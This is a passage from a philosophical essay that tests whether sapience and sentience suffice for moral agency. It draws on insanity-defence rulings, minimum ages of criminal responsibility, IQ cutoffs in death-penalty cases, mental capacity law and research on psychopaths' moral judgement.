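| Model Penal Code, with "criminality" | Whether he could appreciate that it was a crime, and whether he could control himself | Excused only if he lacked substantial capacity to disobey the voice |
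| Kansas | Whether he intended to kill a person | Guilty |

An acquittal would almost certainly not set Adam free, because courts usually commit such defendants to a secure hospital. A conviction in Kansas might have a similar result, because the judge there can consider his illness at sentencing and send him to a mental health facility instead of prison.

The first result in the table depends on whose morality counts. Adam may know that most people condemn killing one's neighbour, yet think they would approve if they had heard what he heard. In 1915 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo discussed a mother who kills a child she loves because she believes God has appeared to her and demanded the sacrifice. He thought it would be wrong to hold her responsible, even though she knows the law forbids the act.

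An English court would reject Adam's insanity defence. In *R v Keal* (2022), Jonathan Keal had tried to kill his parents and grandmother, and he argued that his delusions had compelled him to do it. As Oxford University Press (2022) summarises the Court of Appeal's decision, to succeed with this defence a defendant must have known neither that his act was illegal nor that it was morally wrong by the standards of ordinary people. Keal's claim of compulsion did not meet that test, and the judges upheld his convictions, though the trial judge had sent him to hospital rather than prison. If Adam's neighbour died in England, Adam could still plead diminished responsibility, which reduces murder to manslaughter and so allows for a degree of responsibility between full guilt and none.

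Adam is a hard case for a theory that relies on sapience because he has most of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky include in it. He is aware of himself as acting, he plans, he weighs the reasons he thinks he has, and he even acts from a sense of duty. He may also have been good at chess throughout his illness. He fails in a narrower way, because the voice gives him a reason that doesn't exist and his illness stops him from giving it up when other people point this out. He would still shoot if someone told him about the neighbour's children or explained that no flood was coming.

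A defender of the theory can say that Adam is not reasons-responsive with respect to this act, and so should not be blamed for it. The relevant part of sapience would then have to be a capacity to respond to the real reasons for or against what one is doing. This plausibly explains why we pity Adam, but it commits the defender to saying that the law in Kansas and England is too harsh. It also means that an IQ test or a planning task could not settle whether someone was a moral agent.

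### What the judges disagreed about in Kahler

James Kahler's own case was less sympathetic than Adam's. His wife had left him and taken their three children. In November 2009 he drove to the house where they were staying and shot her, her grandmother and his two teenage daughters, but let his son escape. His lawyers tried to show that severe depression had prevented him from forming the intention to kill. The jury convicted him and chose the death penalty. He then argued that the Constitution entitles defendants to an acquittal if mental illness prevented them from knowing right from wrong.

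The Supreme Court rejected this by six votes to three. Kagan wrote that a rule about criminal responsibility binds every state only if it is so old and so widely accepted that the legal tradition treats it as fundamental. She accepted that courts had excused insane defendants for centuries, but she found no agreement on the test for insanity. Many early judges had mixed questions about intention, understanding and morality when they addressed juries. In the 1980s Congress had seriously considered a rule like Kansas's, which the American Medical Association supported.

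Breyer thought that the older sources did share a principle, that a defendant must be capable of moral understanding. In 1787 an English judge told jurors to consider whether the accused had been "a moral agent, capable of discerning between good and evil". In a 1724 case, a man had shot Lord Onslow because he believed Onslow had bewitched him. Everyone agreed that he had meant to shoot, yet the judge still told the jury to ask whether he could tell good from evil. Breyer also observed that nobody thinks a lion is a criminal, although it intends to kill its prey and so would meet a test of guilt that required only intention.

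He added that defendants who mistake a person for a dog are very rare. Mental illness seldom stops people from knowing what they are doing, but it can give them terrible reasons for doing it. A rule that excuses only people who don't know what they are doing therefore excuses hardly anyone. Arizona had earlier removed the other half of the M'Naghten rule, which excuses defendants who don't know the nature of their act. This made little difference, because someone who doesn't know that he is killing a person also doesn't know that he is doing wrong.

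The disagreement matters because the best argument for treating law as evidence about moral agency was that courts in different times and places might keep reaching the same view of blame. Breyer is more convincing about what English judges told juries, because their talk of good and evil is hard to explain if they cared only about intention. But Kagan is right that the agreement does not extend to a precise test, and the modern states differ more than the old judges did. In 2020 Kansas and four other states had similar rules. The other 45 kept a broader defence, although some of them would convict Adam because he knew the law. The common ground is that a person who had no idea what he was doing does not deserve punishment for it.

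The ruling is weak evidence that Adam would deserve his conviction. Kagan said that the question of blame was difficult and that each state could answer it for itself, without endorsing Kansas's view.

### How old a defendant must be

The writers Breyer quoted often compared insane people with children. In 1628 the English jurist Edward Coke put the "age of discretion" at fourteen. His successor Matthew Hale thought a younger child could be guilty if he could tell good from evil. Modern countries still use both a fixed age and an examination of the individual child, but they choose very different ages.

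| Place | Minimum age of criminal responsibility |
| --- | --- |
| England and Wales | 10 |
| Scotland | 12 (raised from 8) |
| Germany | 14 |
| Japan | 14 |
| Denmark | 15 (14 between 2010 and 2012) |
| China | 16 for most crimes, 14 for a list of serious ones, and 12 for some killings if the country's highest prosecutors approve |

In 1993 an English jury convicted two boys of murdering two-year-old James Bulger. Both were ten when they killed him. English law then presumed that a child between ten and thirteen could not be guilty, so prosecutors had to prove that each boy had known his act was seriously wrong. Parliament abolished that presumption in 1998, and English courts now decide a ten-year-old's guilt much as they would an adult's. Germany could not have prosecuted the boys because they were under fourteen. For defendants aged fourteen to seventeen, German courts also ask whether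 the defendant was mature enough to understand that the act was wrong and to behave accordingly. This resembles the Model Penal Code's insanity test, but it concerns immaturity rather than mental disease.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the treaty on children's rights, recommends a minimum age of criminal responsibility of at least fourteen. In its General Comment No. 24 (2019), the committee reasons that children aged twelve and thirteen are still developing the capacity for abstract reasoning because parts of their frontal cortex are still maturing. It says this makes them unlikely to understand the impact of their actions or to follow criminal proceedings. The committee praises countries with a higher minimum, such as fifteen or sixteen. It opposes lower ages for especially serious crimes, which it thinks legislators usually introduce because of public pressure.

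The first of these reasons supports the sapience requirement, since it makes responsibility depend on reasoning. The concern about proceedings is different, because a boy might understand that hitting his sister was cruel yet be unable to instruct a lawyer. Courts would have good reason not to try him, but his parents could still fairly blame him.

The age limits are also unlikely to track when moral agency begins. The Northern Territory of Australia raised its minimum from ten to twelve in 2023 and lowered it again in 2024, after an election. Eleven-year-olds' understanding of right and wrong did not change with the law. Any fixed age misclassifies some children. Legislators accept this because individual assessments are slow and sometimes mistaken, and could send a twelve-year-old to prison because he is unusually mature. These are good reasons for having a fixed age, but they make the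 age chosen poor evidence about moral agency.

### IQ scores and the death penalty

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002) the US Supreme Court ruled that executing someone with an intellectual disability is unconstitutional. The Court had allowed such executions in 1989, but by 2002 sixteen more states with the death penalty had banned them, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the justices saw a national consensus forming. They also argued that retribution and deterrence, the usual purposes of execution, apply poorly to these defendants. Retribution should match blame, and someone with impaired reasoning and self-control is less to blame. Deterrence works on people who can weigh the consequences beforehand, which these defendants are less able to do.

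Under *Atkins*, a state cannot execute a man with an intellectual disability for murder, but it can still convict him and imprison him for life. The ruling implies that he understands enough to be blamed but too little to receive the gravest punishment, which fits the idea that sapience comes in degrees. However, execution is still a yes-or-no decision, and someone has to decide who has an intellectual disability.

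Doctors usually diagnose intellectual disability by looking for low general intelligence, serious difficulty with everyday skills such as communication or self-care, and onset in childhood. Florida used a strict cutoff for intelligence, and its courts would not hear a prisoner's other evidence of disability unless his IQ score was 70 or below. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down this rule because an IQ score is an estimate.

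The size of the error follows from a standard formula. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a measure of how widely scores are spread. If r is the reliability of the test, which is 1 when its results are perfectly consistent, then

standard error of measurement = 15 × √(1 − r)

An IQ test with a reliability of 0.97 has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and a 95% range extends about twice that far on each side of the score. A man who scores 74 therefore has a range of roughly 69 to 79, which is the range the Court used in *Moore v. Texas* (2017). Because the lower end was below 70, the Texas courts had to consider how Bobby Moore coped with everyday life, not just his score.

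A prisoner with several IQ scores is harder to assess. Joseph Smith, whom an Alabama jury convicted of murder in 1998, had five, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor described in the Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). He scored 75 and 74 at school and 72 around the time of his trial. Years later, he scored 74 on a test given by the state's expert and 78 on one given by his own. All five scores are above 70, but the tester who recorded the 72 said that Smith's true IQ might be as low as 69.

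The average is 74.6. If each test had a standard error of 2.6 and the errors were independent, the standard error of the average would be 2.6 / √5, or about 1.2. The 95% range would then be roughly 72 to 77, and Smith would fall outside the usual definition of low intelligence. But the errors may not be independent, and averaging does not remove a flaw that affects every test. The justices had made a similar point in *Hall*, where the prisoner had seven usable scores between 71 and 80.

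Specialists disagree about how to interpret multiple scores. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented in Smith's case, cited research that a person's higher scores are likely to be more accurate than his lower ones. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities told the Court that when several scores are close together and far below average, the true score may be lower still. Alabama suggested that judges might use the average, the median, the highest score, a composite or the overlap between the error ranges. But none of the experts who had examined Smith had combined his scores in any of these ways.

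The federal trial judge called it a close case. After looking at Smith's school records, his family's testimony and other psychological tests, the judge concluded that Smith had an intellectual disability and ruled out his execution. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Alabama's appeal on how courts should treat multiple scores, but dismissed it on 21 May 2026 without answering the question, so the decision in Smith's favour stood. Sotomayor thought that the lower courts had not considered the competing methods closely enough for the justices to choose between them. Four justices dissented. Alito complained that future hearings would be little more than battles between experts.

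In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court banned the execution of anyone who was under eighteen at the time of the crime, however mature they were. The Court accepts a rigid cutoff for age but not for IQ, partly because IQ scores have a margin of error and age does not. Neither is a very direct measure of what matters for blame. A man with an IQ of 68 may know as well as anyone that murder is wrong, but have much more trouble than most people stopping to think about it when he is frightened or someone is urging him on.

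A defender of the theory can accept all this by separating whether a being is a moral agent from how much blame it deserves. Moral agency might require a minimum of sapience, while the blame an agent deserves still varies above that minimum. The original formula, on which a being either is a moral agent or is not, covers only the first question, and most of the argument in *Atkins* was about the second.

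### Paying for damage without being to blame

Civil courts have been much less willing to excuse people with mental illness. In *McGuire v. Almy* (1937), a Massachusetts case, a nurse was looking after a woman with a serious mental illness in the woman's home. The patient smashed the furniture in her room and threatened to kill anyone who came in. When the nurse went in to take the broken pieces away, the patient hit her on the head with a furniture leg. The nurse sued and won.

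The state's highest court held that someone with a mental illness must pay for intentional harm whenever anyone else would have to, provided that she could form the necessary intention and did, even if she didn't understand that the act was wrong. This is very like the Kansas test for murder, but the judges' reasons were practical. If the patient has money, it seems fairer to use it to compensate the person she injured than to leave that person with the loss. The rule may also encourage relatives to supervise a patient more carefully, and it spares civil courts the disputes about insanity that trouble criminal courts.

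English law goes further in cases of carelessness. In *Dunnage v Randall* (2015), a man with paranoid schizophrenia poured petrol over himself and set it alight, killing himself and badly burning the nephew trying to save him. The Court of Appeal judged his conduct by the standard of a reasonable person without the illness and found him liable, and an insurer covered the claim. English courts do allow for childhood, and judge a child's conduct against that of an ordinary child of the same age. German law is more lenient to adults. It generally exempts someone from liability if a mental disturbance prevented the free exercise of his will, though a court may still order him to pay something if fairness requires it.

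A person can owe compensation without deserving blame, so liability of this kind does not refute the sapience requirement. A woman whose healthy tree falls on a neighbour's car might think it right to help pay for the repairs, but nobody would call her wicked. The cases do, however, challenge a familiar legal figure. Fourie describes what Ngaire Naffine calls the responsible subject, "the classic contractor" who answers for both his civil and his criminal actions. The nurse's patient might have been liable in civil law but not in criminal law for the same blow, struck in the same state of mind.

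### Capacity for one decision at a time

The power to make one's own decisions is another active incident of personhood, and many legal systems used to grant or remove it all at once. A court would declare a man incompetent, and a guardian would take over his money, his medical care and often his choice of home. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 works differently. It presumes that every adult has capacity, and it asks about one decision at a particular time. Someone lacks capacity for that decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to do at least one of four things:

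- understand the relevant information
- retain it for long enough to decide
- use or weigh it in deciding
- communicate the decision

A woman with dementia might be able to decide who visits her and what to eat, but not whether to sell her house. Or she might be able to make that decision on a good morning but not in the evening. Under the Act, an unwise decision does not by itself prove incapacity.

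A case from before the Act illustrates the approach. In the early 1990s, a patient at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, developed gangrene in his foot. He had paranoid schizophrenia and believed he had once had a great career as a doctor. A surgeon thought he would probably die without an amputation, but the patient refused. The judge found that he understood the information about his foot, believed it and had weighed it. He therefore ordered the hospital not to amputate without the patient's consent. The patient survived and kept his foot. If the judge had asked only whether the patient was rational, he would probably have decided the case wrongly.

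The Act tests something like reasons-responsiveness, but the reasons usually concern the person's own interests. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court made an exception in a case about an autistic man, known as JB, who wanted sexual relationships. It held that he had the capacity to decide to have sex only if he could understand that the other person must be able to consent and must in fact consent, which concerns what is owed to someone else. For most decisions, though, a person who understood his own interests well and cared nothing for anyone else's would have capacity under English law.

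### Article 12 and equal legal capacity

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which most countries have joined, challenges this kind of testing. Article 12 says disabled people enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. It requires governments to provide the support people need to exercise that capacity, with safeguards against abuse.

The committee that monitors the convention interpreted this broadly in its General Comment No. 1 (2014). It distinguishes mental capacity, the varying ability to make decisions, from legal capacity, which includes holding rights and exercising them. In the committee's view, a lack of mental capacity can never justify taking away legal capacity. So a country may not deny someone the power to sign a contract or refuse medicine because he does badly on a test of understanding. The committee objects that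 such tests are applied mainly to disabled people and rest on the assumption that assessors can accurately judge how someone else's mind works.

Governments should therefore replace guardians with supporters, who help the person reach his own decision. If nobody can find out what he wants, even after serious efforts, others should act on the best interpretation of his will and preferences rather than on what they think is good for him. For a woman with severe dementia who always hated hospitals, this might mean treating her at home even if her doctors thought a ward would be safer.

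There are good reasons to distrust the older system. Guardians have often controlled decisions that the people in their care could easily have made, including whom to marry, and an assessor can mistake an unusual preference for a failure of understanding. But many psychiatrists and lawyers think the committee has gone too far. Suppose a man in acute psychosis refuses all food because he believes his sister has poisoned it. Supporters can reason with him, taste the food and fetch someone else to cook, and he may still refuse to eat. If equal legal capacity means that nobody can ever override his refusal, he may starve to death. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that the committee's reading threatened other rights of people with mental illness, including the right to health and access to justice.

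Critics also object that the "best interpretation" of an unconscious woman's will is still a decision that someone else makes for her. The committee can rightly answer that it matters a great deal whether the decision follows her values or her doctor's, but this leaves little difference between its approach and good guardianship. Not all governments accept that the text requires the committee's interpretation. When they joined, Australia and Canada declared that they understood the convention to allow others to make decisions for a person in some circumstances.

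A similar argument can be made against the insanity defence. If equal legal capacity means that nobody may disregard Adam's signature on a contract, it is not obvious why his illness should excuse him when he shoots his neighbour. In a 2009 report, the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights said that countries should abolish defences that deny criminal responsibility because of a mental or intellectual disability, and that courts should instead apply the same rules about a defendant's state of mind to everyone, disabled or not. This position is close to the law in Kansas, though the motives were very different.

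One can resist that conclusion. Someone who signs a contract mainly exercises a power, and we may want to protect that power even when people use it badly. Others impose blame on a person, and this is unfair if he could not have understood the reasons against his act. A country might therefore keep the insanity defence while giving people much more control over their own lives. It would then need different standards for different incidents of personhood, an approach the Mental Capacity Act already assumes and the committee largely rejects.

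### The best reply, and the rules it cannot explain

Defenders of the sapience requirement can best reply that legal excuses confirm it. Courts often excuse young children and people with severe delusions, usually because they could not understand what they were doing or could not act on what they understood. These excuses are the best legal evidence available about moral agency.

The reply is sound, but it mainly supports the part of the requirement that was already true by definition, that a moral agent can respond to moral reasons. It gives little support to the part about self-awareness and higher intelligence. Many courts would excuse Adam, who has plenty of both, while Joseph Smith is less intelligent than most people and is still guilty of murder.

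None of the tests requires a court to find that the defendant can feel, so the history of legal excuses gives the sentience requirement no direct support. It does not count against the requirement either, because every defendant in these cases could feel and no lawyer had a reason to raise the question.

The theory can't explain some of the rules. It can explain why there is a minimum age, but not why it is ten in London and fourteen in Berlin. It also doesn't explain why the nurse's patient had to pay, because the judges in Massachusetts were deciding who should bear a loss. Kansas law conflicts with the theory if sapience includes responding to moral reasons, since the state would blame Adam for an act whose wrongness he could not see. The defender can call that law unjust, as Breyer nearly did, but can't then claim that criminal law as a whole supports the theory.

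The committee's reading of Article 12 is harder to dismiss because it is a proposal about what the law should be. Someone who thinks the law should recognise people's powers according to their sapience is recommending what the committee calls discrimination. The theory contains no answer to that charge. One would have to come from cases like that of the starving man, where it is no longer possible both to respect a person's decision and to protect them.

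## Psychopaths, who can reason but seem not to care

Adam, the imaginary man who shoots his neighbour because he believes God ordered it, has a strong sense of duty but a false picture of the world. A psychopath, by contrast, may know exactly what he is doing and what punishment he faces if caught, but he feels little guilt about his victims or sympathy for them. He is sentient, because he feels pleasure and pain. He is also sapient by the standard applied to the rats and monkeys, because he is aware of himself as acting and can weigh reasons. If he is still not a moral agent, then sapience and sentience are not sufficient for moral agency.

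Whether a psychopath is a moral agent depends on what psychopaths lack and on whether lacking it makes blame unfair. Psychologists have worked on the first question, and philosophers mostly on the second.

### The Hare checklist

Most research on psychopathy in prisons uses the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which grew out of work by the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare in the late 1970s. An assessor interviews the prisoner, reads his records and scores him 0, 1 or 2 on each of twenty items, for a maximum of 40. North American researchers usually call someone a psychopath if he scores 30 or more.

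| Group of items | Examples | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpersonal | Superficial charm, grandiosity, manipulation | 8 |
| Affective | Lack of remorse, callousness, shallow emotion | 8 |
| Lifestyle | Impulsiveness, irresponsibility | 10 |
| Antisocial | Early behaviour problems, many kinds of crime | 10 |
| Two items outside the groups | Promiscuity, many short marriages | 4 |

Only the affective items directly concern guilt and sympathy. A man who scored zero on all of them could in principle still reach 32 and count as a psychopath. This is unlikely, since the traits tend to go together, but it means that comparing high and low scorers is not the same as comparing people without a conscience to people with one. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of criminal offenders, reports no meaningful link between total scores and moral decisions, but reports that the separate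 groups of traits were linked to those decisions in different ways.

Antisocial personality disorder is a psychiatric diagnosis that depends much more on conduct than psychopathy does. An adult must show at least three of seven signs, such as repeated lawbreaking, lying, fighting and recklessness, and must have had serious behaviour problems before the age of fifteen. Lack of remorse is one of the seven signs, but the diagnosis does not require it. A man who drinks, fights, loses every job and deeply regrets it afterwards may well have the disorder, but he does not sound much like a psychopath. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that half of prisoners receive this diagnosis. Estimates for psychopathy are much lower, often around 15%, and the main diagnostic manuals do not list it as a separate disorder.

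The checklist also has critics. According to the University of Toronto Mississauga's *Revisiting 'The Psychopath Test'*, the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen reviewed decades of Canadian studies and concluded that little scientific evidence supports the common theories about psychopathy. This matters because a checklist score can affect someone's sentence.

### Hitting a classmate and talking in class

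By the age of three, children will say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting another child is wrong even with the teacher's permission. Psychologists call rules like the one against talking conventional and rules like the one against hitting moral.

In a study published in 1995, the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths draw this distinction. He compared ten men with high checklist scores and ten with low ones. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes that the men were patients in psychiatric hospitals whom English law classed under "psychopathic disorder". Blair told them short stories about a child breaking a rule, and asked whether the act was wrong, how serious it was, why it was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher permitted it. The low scorers separated the two kinds of rule. The high scorers mostly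 did not, and they were less likely to mention the victim's welfare.

The psychopaths in Blair's study said that talking in class was wrong whatever the teacher said, treating a classroom rule as if it were a moral one. Many philosophers concluded that psychopaths do not understand morality, but they attributed the opposite mistake to them, that of thinking hitting is wrong only because there is a rule against it, like parking on a double yellow line. The psychopaths did not say that hitting was acceptable with permission. Blair suggested that they gave these answers to look reformed, in the hope of getting out sooner. If he was right, their answers are poor evidence of what they believed.

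Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove that incentive. They asked 109 prisoners to sort a list of wrongful acts and told them that exactly half would be wrong even if there were no rule against them, so the prisoners could not simply condemn everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts, but IQ and some groups of psychopathic traits did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

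In *Psychopaths and blame*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2013) objects that the new design changed the question. Blair had asked his patients for their own judgement, but the prisoners had to say what most people would think. An anthropologist can learn which acts a community considers sinful without believing that any of them are. Levy also points out that sorting the acts is easier for someone who knows in advance how many belong in each category. By his reading, intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in performance, and a clever person can learn how others use the word "wrong". However, prisoners with stronger affective traits, such as callousness, did worse.

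Psychopaths may know the moral rules perfectly well but regard them as other people's, so Blair's result does not show that they are ignorant of morality, nor does the later result show that they accept it. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a more direct test in which American online workers said either what they personally found acceptable or what society would find acceptable. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ somewhat from others both in their own views and in their beliefs about society's views, though few online workers are psychopaths in Hare's sense.

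### How large the difference is

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies covering 4,376 participants. The studies used two other kinds of test. In one, participants judged whether it is right to kill one person to save several. In the other, they ranked reasons for and against an act, such as stealing a drug for a dying wife.

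The average correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was r = 0.14, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring r gives the share of the variation that the two have in common:

r² = 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02

That is about 2%. The correlation was 0.18 in published samples and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, so even the small average may be too high. Marshall and colleagues concluded that laypeople and many experts may have underestimated how well psychopaths understand morality.

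This is strong evidence against the popular picture of psychopaths as having no idea of right and wrong, but weaker evidence that their moral thinking is normal. Roughly a quarter of the samples came from prisons or forensic hospitals, and the rest were mostly students and members of the public. The analysis also left out the kind of test Blair used, and it counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save five as a sign of abnormal judgement, though many moral philosophers would make that sacrifice.

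More specific studies have found differences roughly where one would expect them. *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders* (Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl, 2011) found that among 222 male offenders, those with higher psychopathy scores cared less about preventing harm and about fairness, but no less about authority, loyalty or purity. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) found that psychopathy impaired judgements about frightening people but hardly affected judgements about injuring them. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders were more willing to excuse accidental harm, and attributed this to a failure to appreciate the victim's experience.

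Other results suggest a gap between judging and acting. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked 102 students whether it was acceptable to harm someone for a greater good and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits gave much the same answers as the others about what was acceptable, but more of them said they would do it.

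Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist whose 1941 book shaped the modern idea of the psychopath, compared him to a colour-blind man who can repeat what others say about colours. Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, thinks this comparison has misled researchers into looking for a total incapacity. If psychopaths' emotions are weaker than other people's rather than absent, their moral judgements should differ in degree, which fits the results better than either a total incapacity or no impairment.

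### Resentment and its limits

Knowing exactly what psychopaths feel would not settle whether to blame them. Much of the philosophical debate about this starts from P. F. Strawson's lecture "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Strawson examined what blame is like between people who deal with one another. He thought philosophers had gone wrong by asking instead whether people's choices have causes.

Suppose a driver runs over a girl's bicycle. If he swerved to avoid a child, she may be upset but has no reason to resent him. If he saw the bicycle and did not bother to brake, she resents him because he showed that her things did not matter to him. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar responses "reactive attitudes". They respond to the goodwill, ill will or indifference people show us, and we have them towards people we regard as fellow participants in a shared moral life.

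We can also suspend these attitudes. When someone has a severe delusion, we may stop arguing with him and start thinking about how to treat, manage or avoid him. Strawson called this the objective attitude. It can include pity or even love, but not resentment.

Psychopaths are difficult for this account because its two main ideas lead to different conclusions about whether it makes sense to resent them. A psychopath who cheats a widow out of her savings is completely indifferent to her, and resentment is a response to such indifference. But if resentment is also a demand that he take her seriously, it is pointless to direct it at someone who cannot see why he should.

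The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that psychopaths' emotional deficiency makes them insensitive to moral reasons, and that this insensitivity removes their criminal responsibility. He accepts that cruelty can belong to psychopaths' characters, so that we may fairly think them cruel. But in his view, we cannot fairly hold them to account for ignoring a kind of reason they cannot grasp.

But "insensitive" could mean either that psychopaths do not recognise moral reasons or that they recognise them and are not moved. The evidence does not support the first reading, except perhaps for some kinds of harm. The second fits the evidence better, but a selfish landlord who knows his tenants are freezing and does not care is also unmoved, and few people would excuse him. Shoemaker needs to show that psychopaths are unable to care rather than simply failing to, and no questionnaire about dilemmas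 can show that.

Levy tries to avoid the issue of moral knowledge altogether. He thinks the amount of blame someone deserves depends partly on what he intended, and that many psychopaths cannot intend the worst kind of harm. The argument has three steps:

1. Killing or injuring a person is especially wrong because a person has plans and a life that he is trying to shape, and the harm interrupts them.
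2. To intend that kind of harm, one must understand what it is to have such a life, which requires the ability to imagine one's own past and future from the inside.
3. Many psychopaths are poor at this. One prisoner told interviewers he meant to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, and had no qualifications for any of them.

On this view, such a psychopath who kills someone has an intention more like that of a person who kills an animal. Levy cites another psychopath who said he felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug. Levy does not claim that every psychopath should escape blame. Those who carry out long business frauds evidently can plan, so the argument may not cover them.

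The third step is the weak point. One of the studies Levy cites about planning did not test psychopaths directly, and a man who is hopeless at planning his own career can still know that his victim was looking forward to seeing her children. Memory and imagination also come in degrees. Levy concludes that many psychopaths deserve significantly less blame, and that some might not be responsible at all. His evidence about planning supports, at most, less blame for some of them, and someone who deserves a little blame is still a moral agent.

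In *The Mad, the Bad, and the Psychopath* (2008), the philosopher Heidi Maibom defends holding psychopaths responsible. She accepts that they have deficits in empathy and practical reasoning, but thinks they have enough of both to understand that their acts are wrong. She also thinks the deficits are moral ones. Callousness and contempt for other people are much of what we mean by calling someone bad, so it would be odd to treat them as an excuse.

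This second point is persuasive about ordinary callousness. A racist who feels nothing when he humiliates a man he despises deserves more blame for feeling nothing. But he can feel sympathy, as he does for his own children. A person who had never been able to feel sympathy for anyone would be in a different position, and calling his condition "moral" does not show that he had a fair chance to be otherwise. Maibom's case is therefore strongest for the psychopaths researchers study, most of whom have weakened emotions and can tell right from wrong about as well as other people.

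### Psychopathy in court

Courts in the United States normally hold psychopaths responsible. The Model Penal Code's insanity test is based on a defendant's capacity to appreciate wrongfulness and control himself, but its second paragraph keeps many psychopaths from using it. That paragraph excludes from "mental disease or defect" any abnormality that shows itself only in repeated criminal or antisocial conduct. Without some such rule, a defendant could offer his criminal record as proof of illness, and a longer record would strengthen his defence.

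The drafters had psychopaths in mind, but the word "only" leaves room for argument. A high score on Hare's checklist also reflects charm, shallow emotion and lack of remorse, so a lawyer could say that her client's abnormality appears in more than his crimes. The client would still have to satisfy the rest of the test, and someone who hid the body and lied to the police will struggle to persuade jurors that he did not appreciate what he had done.

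The exclusion is weak evidence that psychopaths are moral agents. Where it applies, the court does not consider what the defendant could understand or control, because the legislature has already decided the matter, largely for fear of excusing too many people.

Judges have more freedom when they pass sentence. Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012), in *The double-edged sword*, asked 181 American state trial judges to sentence an imaginary man for aggravated battery, a serious form of assault. A psychiatrist had diagnosed the man, who was modelled on a real offender, as a psychopath. Some of the judges also read expert evidence of a biological cause for his condition.

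Judges sentenced a psychopathic offender to an average of 13.93 years when they read only about his diagnosis, and to 12.83 years, about 8% less, when they also read about its biological cause, according to Time's *My Brain Made Me Do It*. The biological evidence had more influence when the defence presented it. The judges still thought the offender was legally and morally responsible.

Both averages are well above nine years, which Science News' *Psychopaths get time off for bad brains* gives as the usual sentence in real courts for offenders who commit this crime and are not psychopaths. The experiment can't show whether the diagnosis caused this difference of four or five years, because every judge read about a psychopath. The imaginary crime may also have been worse than average.

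It is also unclear why the biological evidence should have mattered. Everyone's character, good or bad, has some basis in the brain. An abnormal brain can explain why someone feels no remorse, but with or without that explanation, the judges had to decide whether a person without remorse deserves less punishment. As the expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out, antisocial personality disorder and addiction also have biological bases, so a consistent judge would have to reduce a great many sentences.

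Researchers have called neurobiological evidence a double-edged sword because it can make an offender seem less to blame and more dangerous. To test this, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments*, asked 330 participants separately about prison and compulsory hospital treatment. Evidence of a brain disorder led people to choose less time in prison and more time in hospital than similar psychological evidence did. In Strawson's terms, they shifted somewhat from resenting the offender towards managing him, but he would not necessarily go free any sooner.

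### What Véliz wants psychopaths to show

In *Moral zombies*, Carissa Véliz (2021) holds that nothing can be a moral agent without feeling pleasure and pain. She uses psychopaths to argue that intelligence is not enough, in reply to the possible objection that today's algorithms fail to be moral agents only because they are not yet clever enough. Psychopaths, she says, are as intelligent as other adults, sometimes more so, but they are not full moral agents because without guilt or sympathy they cannot appreciate moral reasons.

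She relies here on an earlier paper of Levy's and describes psychopaths as people with no moral conviction, who can only report what others believe. Evidence since then, and some from before, shows that this description is too strong. If most psychopaths are moral agents who deserve somewhat less blame, or even the usual amount, they are not examples of intelligence without moral agency.

A more modest version of the argument holds whether or not psychopaths are responsible. Someone can reason very well and care very little about other people, so we have no good reason to expect that a machine would start to care once it reasoned well enough. But this argument is about moral motivation, and a cruel or indifferent agent may still be a moral agent.

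Véliz anticipates the objection that psychopaths should count as moral agents on her account because they feel pain and pleasure. She replies that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, and that agents may also need moral emotions such as compassion, regret and guilt. This reply is consistent, and it amounts to giving up the sufficiency claim.

She then suggests that psychopaths may be less sentient than other people, since people who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. If so, sentience could explain their deficiency after all. But this correlation does not show that one trait causes the other, and a boxer who barely notices a punch can be kind. Psychopaths also pose a problem for her claim that we need to have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it, because they have felt pain and still do not seem to care about anyone else's.

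### A third condition

If a psychopath with no capacity for guilt or sympathy is not a moral agent, a defender of the theory could add what he lacks to the formula:

moral agent(x) ⇔ sapient(x) and sentient(x) and capable of moral emotion(x)

The claim that sapience and sentience are sufficient for moral agency covers every possible being that has both, so an imagined psychopath can refute it. It is easy enough to imagine a man who has both but has no capacity for concern at all. He would be like a poker player who responds to every reason within the game and to no others. Maibom might still call him bad. But criticism could never give him a reason beyond the threat of consequences, and it is hard to see what holding him responsible would involve apart from restraining him. The original sufficiency claim is therefore probably false, though people who score high on Hare's checklist do not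 show that it is.

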